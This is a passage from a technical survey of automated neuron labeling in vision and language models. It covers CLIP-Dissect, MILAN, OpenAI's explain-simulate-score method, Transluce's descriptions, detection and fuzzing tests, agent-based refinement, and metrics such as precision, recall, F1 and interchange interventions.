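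Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 in the earlier work. Based on Dalal and colleagues' own figures, the closest comparisons are 32 with 20 for confirmed labels, and 29 with 19 for labels that also passed the rank test. The increase could come from the network, the images or both, since both changed. The result shows that the method can work on a second network. But six of the 32 neurons had the same label, "snowy_mountain", and snowy mountains were one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognize. Neurons this close to the output may partly reflect the network's answer, so their labels are less useful for explaining how it reached that answer.

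Fetching images by keyword adds its own errors. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, that a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch with that name. That version also used looser groups, with a cutoff at 50% of the maximum, and combined the top 50 classes for each neuron. Neuron 5 got 15 words, including "arm", "ceiling", "lamp" and "table", which describe the inside of almost any room.

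### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for annotated images by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching images and texts similar. CLIP can therefore score how well any word fits any image by comparing their vectors.

The method needs a set of unlabeled images and a list of possible names, which was usually the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every word against every image. The network being studied processes the same images, and the method averages each neuron's activation map to get one number per image. It then labels each neuron with the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the images.

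How to measure the match matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, because the correct name of an output neuron is simply the name of its class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, found the right name for 15.9% of neurons. They suspect that it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, which found 95.0%, concentrates on the images with the highest activations. In simplified form, the score of a word t is

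score(t) = Σ log p(t | x) − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over the neuron's top images x, and p(t | x) is the probability CLIP gives the word t for that image. The second term lowers the score of words that would suit the top images of many neurons. Suppose a neuron has three top images, and CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.4 and "zebra" 0.3 on each. Using the sum alone, "animal" scores higher, at −2.75 compared with −3.61 for "zebra". But if p(t) is 0.02 for "animal" and 0.001 for "zebra", then with λ = 1 the scores are 1.16 and 3.30, so the neuron gets the more specific name, "zebra". The full version uses the top 100 images and gives less weight to lower-ranked ones.

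CLIP-Dissect labeled five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. CLIP-Dissect could also sometimes name things that were in none of the images it used. With a dataset that had no dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It labeled one heron neuron correctly from pictures that included dolphins. This is possible because images without herons still differ in how much they resemble one, as measured by both CLIP and the network.

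The method does worse on simple visual patterns, partly because it ignores where in the picture a neuron fires. It labeled one early neuron "zebra," though that neuron probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater," though that one probably responds to blue. It missed that a third responds to white backgrounds. The method also depends on how well CLIP represents the images, so it may fail on specialized ones such as astronomical photographs.

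Hidden-layer neurons have no correct label to check against, so two evaluators compared each neuron's label with its ten most activating images. The average score was 0.655, where 1 means that a label fits most of the images and 0 that it fits few of them. Labels fit best in the earliest and latest layers. Oikarinen and Weng also found that labels tended to fit images in the top 0.1% of activations, but that many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label.

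### Describing a neuron in free text

A method that chooses from a word list can't describe a neuron as detecting "splashes of water" unless the list includes that phrase. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, a system that writes its own descriptions. They showed people 15 image regions that strongly activated a neuron and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, then trained a captioning model to produce similar descriptions from the regions.

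MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions for a new neuron and uses nearly the same formula as CLIP-Dissect to pick one. The formula favors a description that is likely given the regions but unlikely for neurons in general, which discourages empty phrases. The results can be quite specific, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks left out of its training and scored how closely its wording matched human descriptions. On ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 for compositional explanations. This measure is biased toward MILAN, which had learned to write like the people whose descriptions served as the standard, whereas compositional explanations are logical formulas with many ORs and don't resemble those people's sentences. MILAN did worse on unfamiliar things. It called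 brass instruments noodle dishes, and it left out the cupcakes when describing a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. Sometimes it described the scene around the active region instead of the region itself.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which replaces this custom training with existing models. The method first adds cropped versions of the images, so small details get their own pictures. A model describes the images that activate the neuron most, and GPT condenses those descriptions into a few candidate labels, such as "swimming shark". An image generator then makes new pictures for each label, and the method keeps the label whose pictures activate the neuron most strongly. Because the new pictures don't come from the original dataset, a label that only describes a quirk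 of that dataset is less likely to be chosen.

### Rejecting labels that fail

Describe-and-Dissect always keeps its best candidate label, even if every candidate is bad. Ji and colleagues use generated images to reject labels as well. They group a neuron's top image crops and use CLIP to pick the two best concepts for each group from a fixed list. They then generate pictures of each concept and measure its activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both labels came from the neuron's top images.

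For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.3%, against 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list and 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect. The method calculates this mean after discarding every hypothesis whose rate is below the initial average, which guarantees a higher number. If four hypotheses have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the two below their average of 0.55 raises it to 0.85 without improving any label.

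Without the verification step, the mean was 72.9%, still well ahead of the other methods. However, that version still skips neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out from their usual ones, and those neurons may be the hardest to label. On output neurons, where the right names are known, Ji and colleagues' labels were barely closer to the truth than CLIP-Dissect's (0.455 against 0.446 on one measure of similarity in meaning). The method therefore helps people decide which labels to rely on mainly by leaving out bad labels, rather than by finding much better ones.

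The check depends on the quality of the generated pictures. When Ji and colleagues studied a network trained on satellite images, the generator's pictures differed from those images in perspective and texture. The mean activation rate was 75.5%, compared with around 85% for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

### When the right name is missing

| Method | What it needs besides the network | What it produces | What happens if the right concept is missing |
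|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with labeled regions | One concept from a fixed list | No label, or a related concept |
| Compositional explanations | Images with labeled regions | A logical formula | A list of things that share the missing property |
| Concept induction | Images with lists of objects, a class hierarchy, a web image search | A class of objects, or a combination | An object that appears in the same images |
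| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabeled images, a word list, CLIP | One word from the list | The nearest word |
| MILAN | Human descriptions of neurons, for training | A free-text phrase | A vague or mistaken phrase |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Unlabeled images, a captioning model, a language model, an image generator | A free-text phrase | The best of the wrong candidates |
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify | Unlabeled images, a concept list, CLIP, an image generator | One or more concepts that passed a test | Often no label |

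Oikarinen and Weng tested how much the word list matters by comparing CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50's output neurons with the true class names, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names, 0.53 with 20,000 common words and 0.42 with 3,000. CLIP-Dissect labels every neuron whichever list it uses, so someone who sees only the label can't tell whether the list lacked a better word. The match score helps identify poor labels. Labels that scored above a cutoff the researchers chose had an average human rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for those below it.

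A huge vocabulary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Concept induction has two million categories, but it can use them only through the objects people listed in the images. If nobody listed stripes, a neuron for stripes has to be named after some striped object. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that colors, contrasts or the arrangement of lines may activate some of their neurons.

Testing the label on new images may not reveal this kind of mistake either, since nearly every picture of a zebra has stripes. A better test of the label "zebra" would use pictures that show stripes or a zebra's shape but not both, such as a striped shirt and a plain-coated horse.

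## Describing a neuron in a language model

A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token, and that activation may depend on the token itself, the topic, the grammar or anything else earlier in the passage. Text also has no equivalent of a picture with labeled regions. Since 2023, researchers have therefore mostly asked another language model to read passages that activate the neuron and describe the pattern in free text.

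### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced a three-step method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. In the first step, an explainer model, GPT-4, reads passages on which the neuron fires strongly and writes a short description of the neuron. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the passages came from 60,000 random 64-token excerpts, and that GPT-4 received the five with the highest activations. The prompt listed every token next to its activation, rescaled from 0 to 10.

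In the second step, a simulator (also GPT-4) receives the description and a new passage without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. It assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If 8 has a probability of 70% and 6 has 30%, the prediction is 7.4.

The third step scores the description by the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

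r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)² ]

The sums run over all tokens t, and ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with two candidate descriptions:

| | The | bank | raised | interest | rates | again | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
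| True activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "words about finance" | 0 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Simulated from "the phrase 'interest rates'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |

For the first description, the averages are 3 and 4, the products in the numerator add up to 44, and the two sums of squares are 86 and 70. The score is therefore 44/√6,020, or 0.57. The description is too broad, and the worst error is the strong activation it predicts on "bank". Halving all the predictions would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

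A real score pools the tokens of several passages. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages might contain no strong activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Bills and colleagues also tried putting the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL to see how much its output changed. This test is more direct but took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

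### The 2023 result

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. The scores are correlations, so squaring them gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for, which is 64% for a score of 0.8 but only about 2% for 0.151. OpenAI called most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting", and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-described neurons were mostly in early layers. An independent audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), reports high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

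A score near the average is weak evidence that a description captures anything. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested 400 of these neurons, for which GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A rule that ignored the descriptions and used only the order of passages in OpenAI's files, where the five strongest come first, averaged 0.227. The rule works because tokens in the top passages have higher activations on average, so it can score above zero even though it predicts the same value for every token in a passage. Even predicting each passage's true average activation at every token scored only 0.288 on average. Scores near 0.8 therefore usually require accurate predictions for individual tokens.

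### Why most scores were low

A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the simulator misused a good description, that a short description wasn't enough, or that the neuron has no simple pattern. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but later experiments give some evidence about each.

The explainer was part of the problem, as OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Choi and colleagues show that the result of a single attempt can also depend heavily on luck. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single explainer produced five descriptions with scores from 0.01 to 0.86. The worst mentioned "technical information or official documentation", while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". With only one attempt, a neuron that responds to a simple spelling pattern could easily have looked meaningless.

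The prompt's format matters less when the explainer is a stronger model. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain passage followed by its most activating tokens. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but stayed at 0.17 with GPT-4. The new prompt was still worth using because it was less than half as long.

Changing only the simulator can have a larger effect. Choi and colleagues scored the same human-written descriptions of 100 neurons with two simulators, and the average score was 0.34 with one and 0.55 with the other. The higher-scoring simulator had been trained for the task, so it may have used the descriptions better. But it may also have learned associations between descriptions and activations that a person wouldn't recognize. Feldhus and Kopf similarly object to simulation in general because it is hard to know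 whether a high score reflects the description or the simulator's own pattern-matching. Scores from different simulators are therefore not directly comparable.

The effect of short descriptions is harder to isolate. Even someone who knew everything about a neuron that responds to three unrelated things would struggle to describe it in one phrase. Newer methods allow several descriptions per neuron, and *NeuronScope* (2026) uses one agent to split a description into the separate conditions under which the neuron fires.

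An experiment by Bills and colleagues provides the best evidence that low scores were often due to the neurons themselves. They searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could describe, alternating between writing a description of a direction and adjusting the direction to match the simulated activations more closely. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some patterns in that layer well. However, the search was designed to raise this score, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses those directions in its computation.

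### What Transluce changed

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the model uses SwiGLU, they wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative poles. The two poles of one neuron were related. It was most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on phrases like "east coast" and "eastern Sierra".

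They began with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and generated 50 candidate descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons. To get more varied candidates, they changed the example task in the prompt and showed between 10 and 20 top passages, with the most activating tokens highlighted. They scored each candidate on the top 20 passages from a separate set of text, plus five random passages, which lower the scores of descriptions that would fit almost anything. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the highest-scoring descriptions directly. For the final database, they used the trained model to generate 25 candidates per pole and kept the one that scored highest.

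Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to read a description and a passage and predict all the activations in one pass. They trained a first version on random candidates, used it to select better descriptions, and trained a second version on those. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

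Choi and colleagues also had human descriptions for 100 of the neurons. On new text, the automatic descriptions of these neurons averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human expert's, and scored higher on 75 of them. The expert could check each description's score and revise it, but tried only about three per neuron, while the explainer tried 25. The trained simulator might also favor machine-written descriptions, since it had learned from them, so the researchers repeated the comparison using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without this training. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but by less (0.38 against 0.34). This is good evidence that automatic descriptions were at least as good as a careful person's on this test.

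The increase from OpenAI's 0.151 is much harder to interpret, because the model under study, the text and the simulator all changed. Comparisons within Transluce's own experiments are more informative. Choosing among more candidates steadily raised the score, with diminishing returns. The untrained explainer needed 150 candidates to match the trained one's score with 50. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores, possibly because the candidates became less varied.

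### Asking a judge whether the neuron fires

Simulation requires a prediction at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed an easier test called detection. Another language model, the judge, reads a description and five passages, and marks whether each passage fits the description. Half of all the passages activate the unit, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. If the judge accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 90 of 100 others, the score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

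Detection checks whether a description identifies the right kind of passage, but not the right token. A second test, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each passage and checks whether the description applies to them. Scores on the two tests can differ sharply. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a unit's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The description was specific enough to identify the marked verbs, but such verbs also appear in many passages that don't activate the unit.

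Scoring 100,000 units on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B as the judge, would cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost an estimated $3,600 or $18,700, depending on the method. The savings make it practical to test passages from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. Fuzzing and detection also agreed with human ratings of the descriptions about as well as simulation did, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation.

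Paulo and colleagues designed these tests for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are zero on most tokens. A SwiGLU neuron is rarely exactly zero, so testing it requires a rule for when it counts as active. They counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active at a token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons' median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.53 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. The sparse autoencoder features scored 0.81 and 0.83.

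This seems to conflict with Transluce's good results on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The most likely explanation is that Choi and colleagues scored mostly top-activating passages, whereas Paulo and colleagues' standard test draws passages equally from ten ranges of activation. A description can predict a neuron's strongest activations well but its ordinary ones badly, as people did with photographs in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. The explainers and scoring methods also differed, so the range of activations may not explain the whole gap.

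In a fuzzing test, the number of marked tokens can reveal which passages are activating. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests of sparse autoencoder features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and activating ones had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model judges reached 0.838. Chen found no sign that the judges were exploiting the count, and does not claim that published rankings are wrong. Still, anyone reporting a fuzzing score should also report the accuracy a rule can reach on the same items without the description. Detection avoids this problem because its passages have no marks.

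### Agents that write their own tests

One-pass description depends on which passages are in the probe dataset. If a neuron's top passages all contain "interest rates", it could be responding to the phrase, to "rates" alone or to monetary policy. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that an activation shows where a unit fired but not always which token caused it. The neuron might fire on "rates" only because "interest" came before it. To find out what the neuron responds to, someone could run "The hotel raised its room rates" and "The central bank tightened policy" through the model.

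Agents automate this process. OpenAI had already raised scores in 2023 by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing the activations. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that studies image networks by generating and editing pictures, recording the activations and planning its next experiment. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to sparse autoencoder features in language models. Its agent starts with four possible descriptions based on the ten passages that activate the feature most. It writes a test text for each description, measures the activation, then accepts, rejects or revises the description, or tries another text.

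The existing description of one feature was English contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which keep two processes from changing the same data at once. The agent confirmed this in several programming languages. It also tried a sentence about turning a door lock, which a list of top passages might never have included, and found that it did not activate the feature.

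Han and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with ones that the same model, GPT-5, wrote in one pass, using ten features from each of four layers in three language models. With the agent's descriptions, the average success rate at writing new activating text rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the average score for predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent had already written activating text while refining its descriptions, which may explain the larger gain on that test.

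Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, make a stronger claim for repeatedly revising descriptions than their evidence supports. Their agent tests each description on 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that should not, then ranks the original description and up to four revisions on seven measures. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, the original therefore ranked first 36% of the time, more than the 20% expected by chance.

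Their individual examples are more convincing. For example, the original description of one feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting but not that the text was in informal French. All four revisions added the French. They also ran their search for relevant units directly on the MLP neurons of a transformer trained with most of its weights at zero, and it found neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire have since also used agents to describe neurons.

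An agent's main advantage is that it can test competing descriptions that fit all the collected passages. It can still miss a response that none of its descriptions suggests, because it won't write a text to test for it. It also needs many more model calls per neuron, so it makes sense to describe most neurons in one pass and then use an agent on the few that matter for a question.

### Choosing the examples

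Most of the evidence on which examples to show an explainer comes from sparse autoencoder features, and it may not fully apply to neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing accuracy rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, then dipped to 0.75 with 60, so around 20 to 40 is a reasonable start. If the budget allows several candidate descriptions, each can use a different sample of examples, as Transluce's did.

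Descriptions based on examples from ten equal activation ranges had an average fuzzing score of 0.77, against 0.73 for those based on top examples only, but the better choice varied between features. For one feature, the top examples produced a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples clearly concerned food and leftovers, and the resulting description had a detection score of 0.89. The wider sample produced a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

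Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider it especially sensible to use top examples for MLP neurons, whose weaker activations are often noisy. A good compromise is to write some candidate descriptions from the top examples and others from the whole activation range, then choose between them by testing them on new passages from across that range. If the chosen description works only for the strongest activations, it should be worded as the narrower claim "fires most strongly on interest rates" rather than "detects interest rates".

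When a neuron has two poles, each pole needs its own examples, description and score. Ranking activations by absolute value would mix the poles and would have hidden the east–west pattern in Transluce's neuron.

Near misses, such as "won't" for a supposed detector of "can't", are most useful for testing a description. Random non-activating passages are too easy, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, because they seldom contain the word being tested. A judge could then score well with the description "the word 'lock'" even if the neuron fires only on locks in code. Adding passages about door locks would reveal the mistake. Researchers should label each passage by the neuron's measured activation rather than the writer's expectation, because some intended near misses will activate the neuron.

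## Checking whether a label fits the neuron

A label can be wrong in two ways. It can cover inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire, as "the word 'lock'" does for a neuron that fires only on locks in computer code. It can also miss inputs on which the neuron fires, as "can't" would for a neuron that responds to every contraction ending in "n't". Many common checks detect only one of these mistakes.

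### Precision and recall

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images, and there are two candidate labels. "Dog" is true of 1,000 images, including all 100 on which the neuron fires. "Black labrador" is true of only 60, but the neuron fires on 50 of them. Two fractions measure the two kinds of mistake:

recall = (images where the neuron fires and the label is true) / (images where the neuron fires)

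precision = (images where the neuron fires and the label is true) / (images where the label is true)

"Dog" has a recall of 100/100 = 1.0 and a precision of 100/1,000 = 0.1. "Black labrador" has a recall of 50/100 = 0.5 and a precision of 50/60 = 0.83. The F1 score combines the two fractions and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is about 0.18 for "dog" and 0.63 for "black labrador". Using "black labrador" to predict when the neuron fires would give 60 wrong predictions, compared with 900 for "dog". But a researcher who measured only recall would choose "dog".

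A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits, as Bau and colleagues did with online workers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's activating inputs that the label fits. Suppose a neuron labelled "dog" responds to 100 of 10,000 images, all of them dogs, but the set contains 1,000 dogs. Workers shown those 100 images would approve the label without seeing the 900 dogs that don't activate the neuron. The check is popular partly because it takes little work, since nobody has to examine the other 9,900 images.

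Tests that use generated pictures have the opposite weakness. Ji and colleagues use the activation rate, which is the share of pictures generated from a label that activate the neuron. This is a form of precision, so it doesn't fall when a label is too narrow. If a neuron fired on every dog, the label "black labrador" would get a perfect score, because every picture of a black labrador would activate the neuron.

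Papers differ on which fraction they call precision and which they call recall. The names swap if we treat the neuron as a detector of dogs instead of treating the label as a prediction about the neuron. The same three researchers use the names the other way round in a later paper, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers.

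### What each metric ignores

Here are the scores of both labels on the metrics that researchers use most, counting the neuron as simply on or off:

| Metric | "Dog" | "Black labrador" | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | Images on which the neuron is silent |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.83 | Firings that the label misses |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.63 | How strongly the neuron fires |
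| Intersection over union | 0.10 | 0.45 | How strongly the neuron fires |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.64 | The scale of the activations |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.75 | How rare the firings are |

F1 and intersection over union (IoU) rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Both need a cutoff above which the neuron counts as firing, and they treat an activation just above the cutoff the same as the strongest one. Correlation can use the activation values directly, without a cutoff.

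AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the label gives a higher value to a random image on which the neuron fires than to a random image on which it is silent, with ties counting as half. "Dog" scores well because it wrongly includes only 900 of the 9,900 silent images, or 9%, even though those 900 outnumber the firings nine to one. Plain accuracy, the share of images the label classifies correctly, has a similar problem, since a label that is true of no image would be 99% accurate here.

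### Damaging a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by starting with a good label and making it worse. In the missing labels test, they randomly delete half of the inputs for which the label is true, which makes the label too specific. In the extra labels test, they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the label too general. The score should fall in both cases. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. It must do this both for units in real image and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

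| Metric | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |

These figures are for the real models. Only five metrics passed every test: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

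Most failures occurred with neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a label is true of exactly the 100 images on which our neuron fires, and we broaden it to cover 100 wrong images as well. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67, but AUROC drops only to 0.995. If the neuron fired on 10 images and we added 10 wrong ones, AUROC would fall by 0.0005, too little to count. Many real neurons fire this rarely, so an AUROC close to 1 is weak evidence that a label isn't too broad.

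Correlation fails when half the sample is top-activating inputs and half is random ones, which is how OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. If we test "dog" on 25 images that activate the neuron and 25 random ones, the random half contains only two or three dogs, so the label's precision in this sample is about 0.92 instead of 0.1. The problem is widespread because simulation scores are the usual way to judge descriptions of neurons in language models. Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that correlated simulated with real activations and only one that used F1, although not all ten necessarily sampled this way.

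A metric can pass these tests and still have flaws. Cosine similarity passes, but its value changes if a constant is added to every activation, even though this doesn't change what the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also used neurons whose meaning they knew to check whether each metric scored correct labels higher than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, although it had failed the missing labels test. Most of these neurons were in the final layer, so the ranking may differ for hidden neurons.

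Correlation on a random sample is a good default if the sample is large enough to contain plenty of firings. Otherwise, researchers can measure precision and recall on separate sets of inputs and combine them into F1.

### OpenAI's best descriptions on new text

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly chose 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 of these, more than the 1,000 OpenAI reported.

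To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

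The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons therefore did not activate on about a third of the text that should have activated them, and half of the strings that did activate them did not fit their descriptions. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in one about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

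The recall figure may be somewhat too low, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. If a description covered only what strongly activates a neuron, every weak activation it missed lowered its recall. The cutoff can't explain the low precision, because a low cutoff makes it easier for a matching word to count as a success.

Across the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original score. The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, but a description that scored 0.95 was still no more reliable than one that scored 0.8. Huang and colleagues show how a bad description can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used five top-activating passages, which would all contain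 "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 mentions "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the mistake would almost never show up.

Some descriptions were too vague to test properly, because errors can't be counted when it's unclear which inputs a description covers. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". One description, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might or might not include pasta. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

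### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This swap is called an interchange intervention. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer this way.

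They then swapped many neurons at once, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions assigned the concept to them and swapped the highest-ranked ones. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons. For numbers, using the descriptions worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the effect.

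This is good evidence against using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence about the 300 best descriptions, because the concepts in this test covered about 80,000 descriptions, most of which must have had low scores. The descriptions were also about what makes a neuron fire, not its effect.

### Baselines a label has to beat

We can't interpret an F1 of 0.56 or an accuracy of 0.6 unless we know what a wrong label would score. The simplest way to find out is to give each neuron another neuron's label and score it. Huang and colleagues got an average F1 of 0.00 this way, so GPT-4's descriptions clearly captured something, though they were far from perfect. On Paulo and colleagues' balanced tests, shuffled descriptions scored about 0.5, so a label has to score higher than 0.5 to beat the baseline.

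The baseline has to allow the same adjustments as the method being tested. When Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to match a description using 16 neurons with similar descriptions, the F1 rose to 0.73. A probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their descriptions added only 0.04.

Comparing neurons with random directions in the same layer tests whether the neuron basis is special, and the result depends on the layer. Random mixtures of AlexNet's channels produced far fewer concept detectors than the channels themselves, but *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to describe than random directions. This fits the argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Researchers at Goodfire have since run the same test on MLP neurons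 in current language models.

A network with random weights is a harder baseline, since it shows how much of a result would appear without training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of the resulting features, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones.

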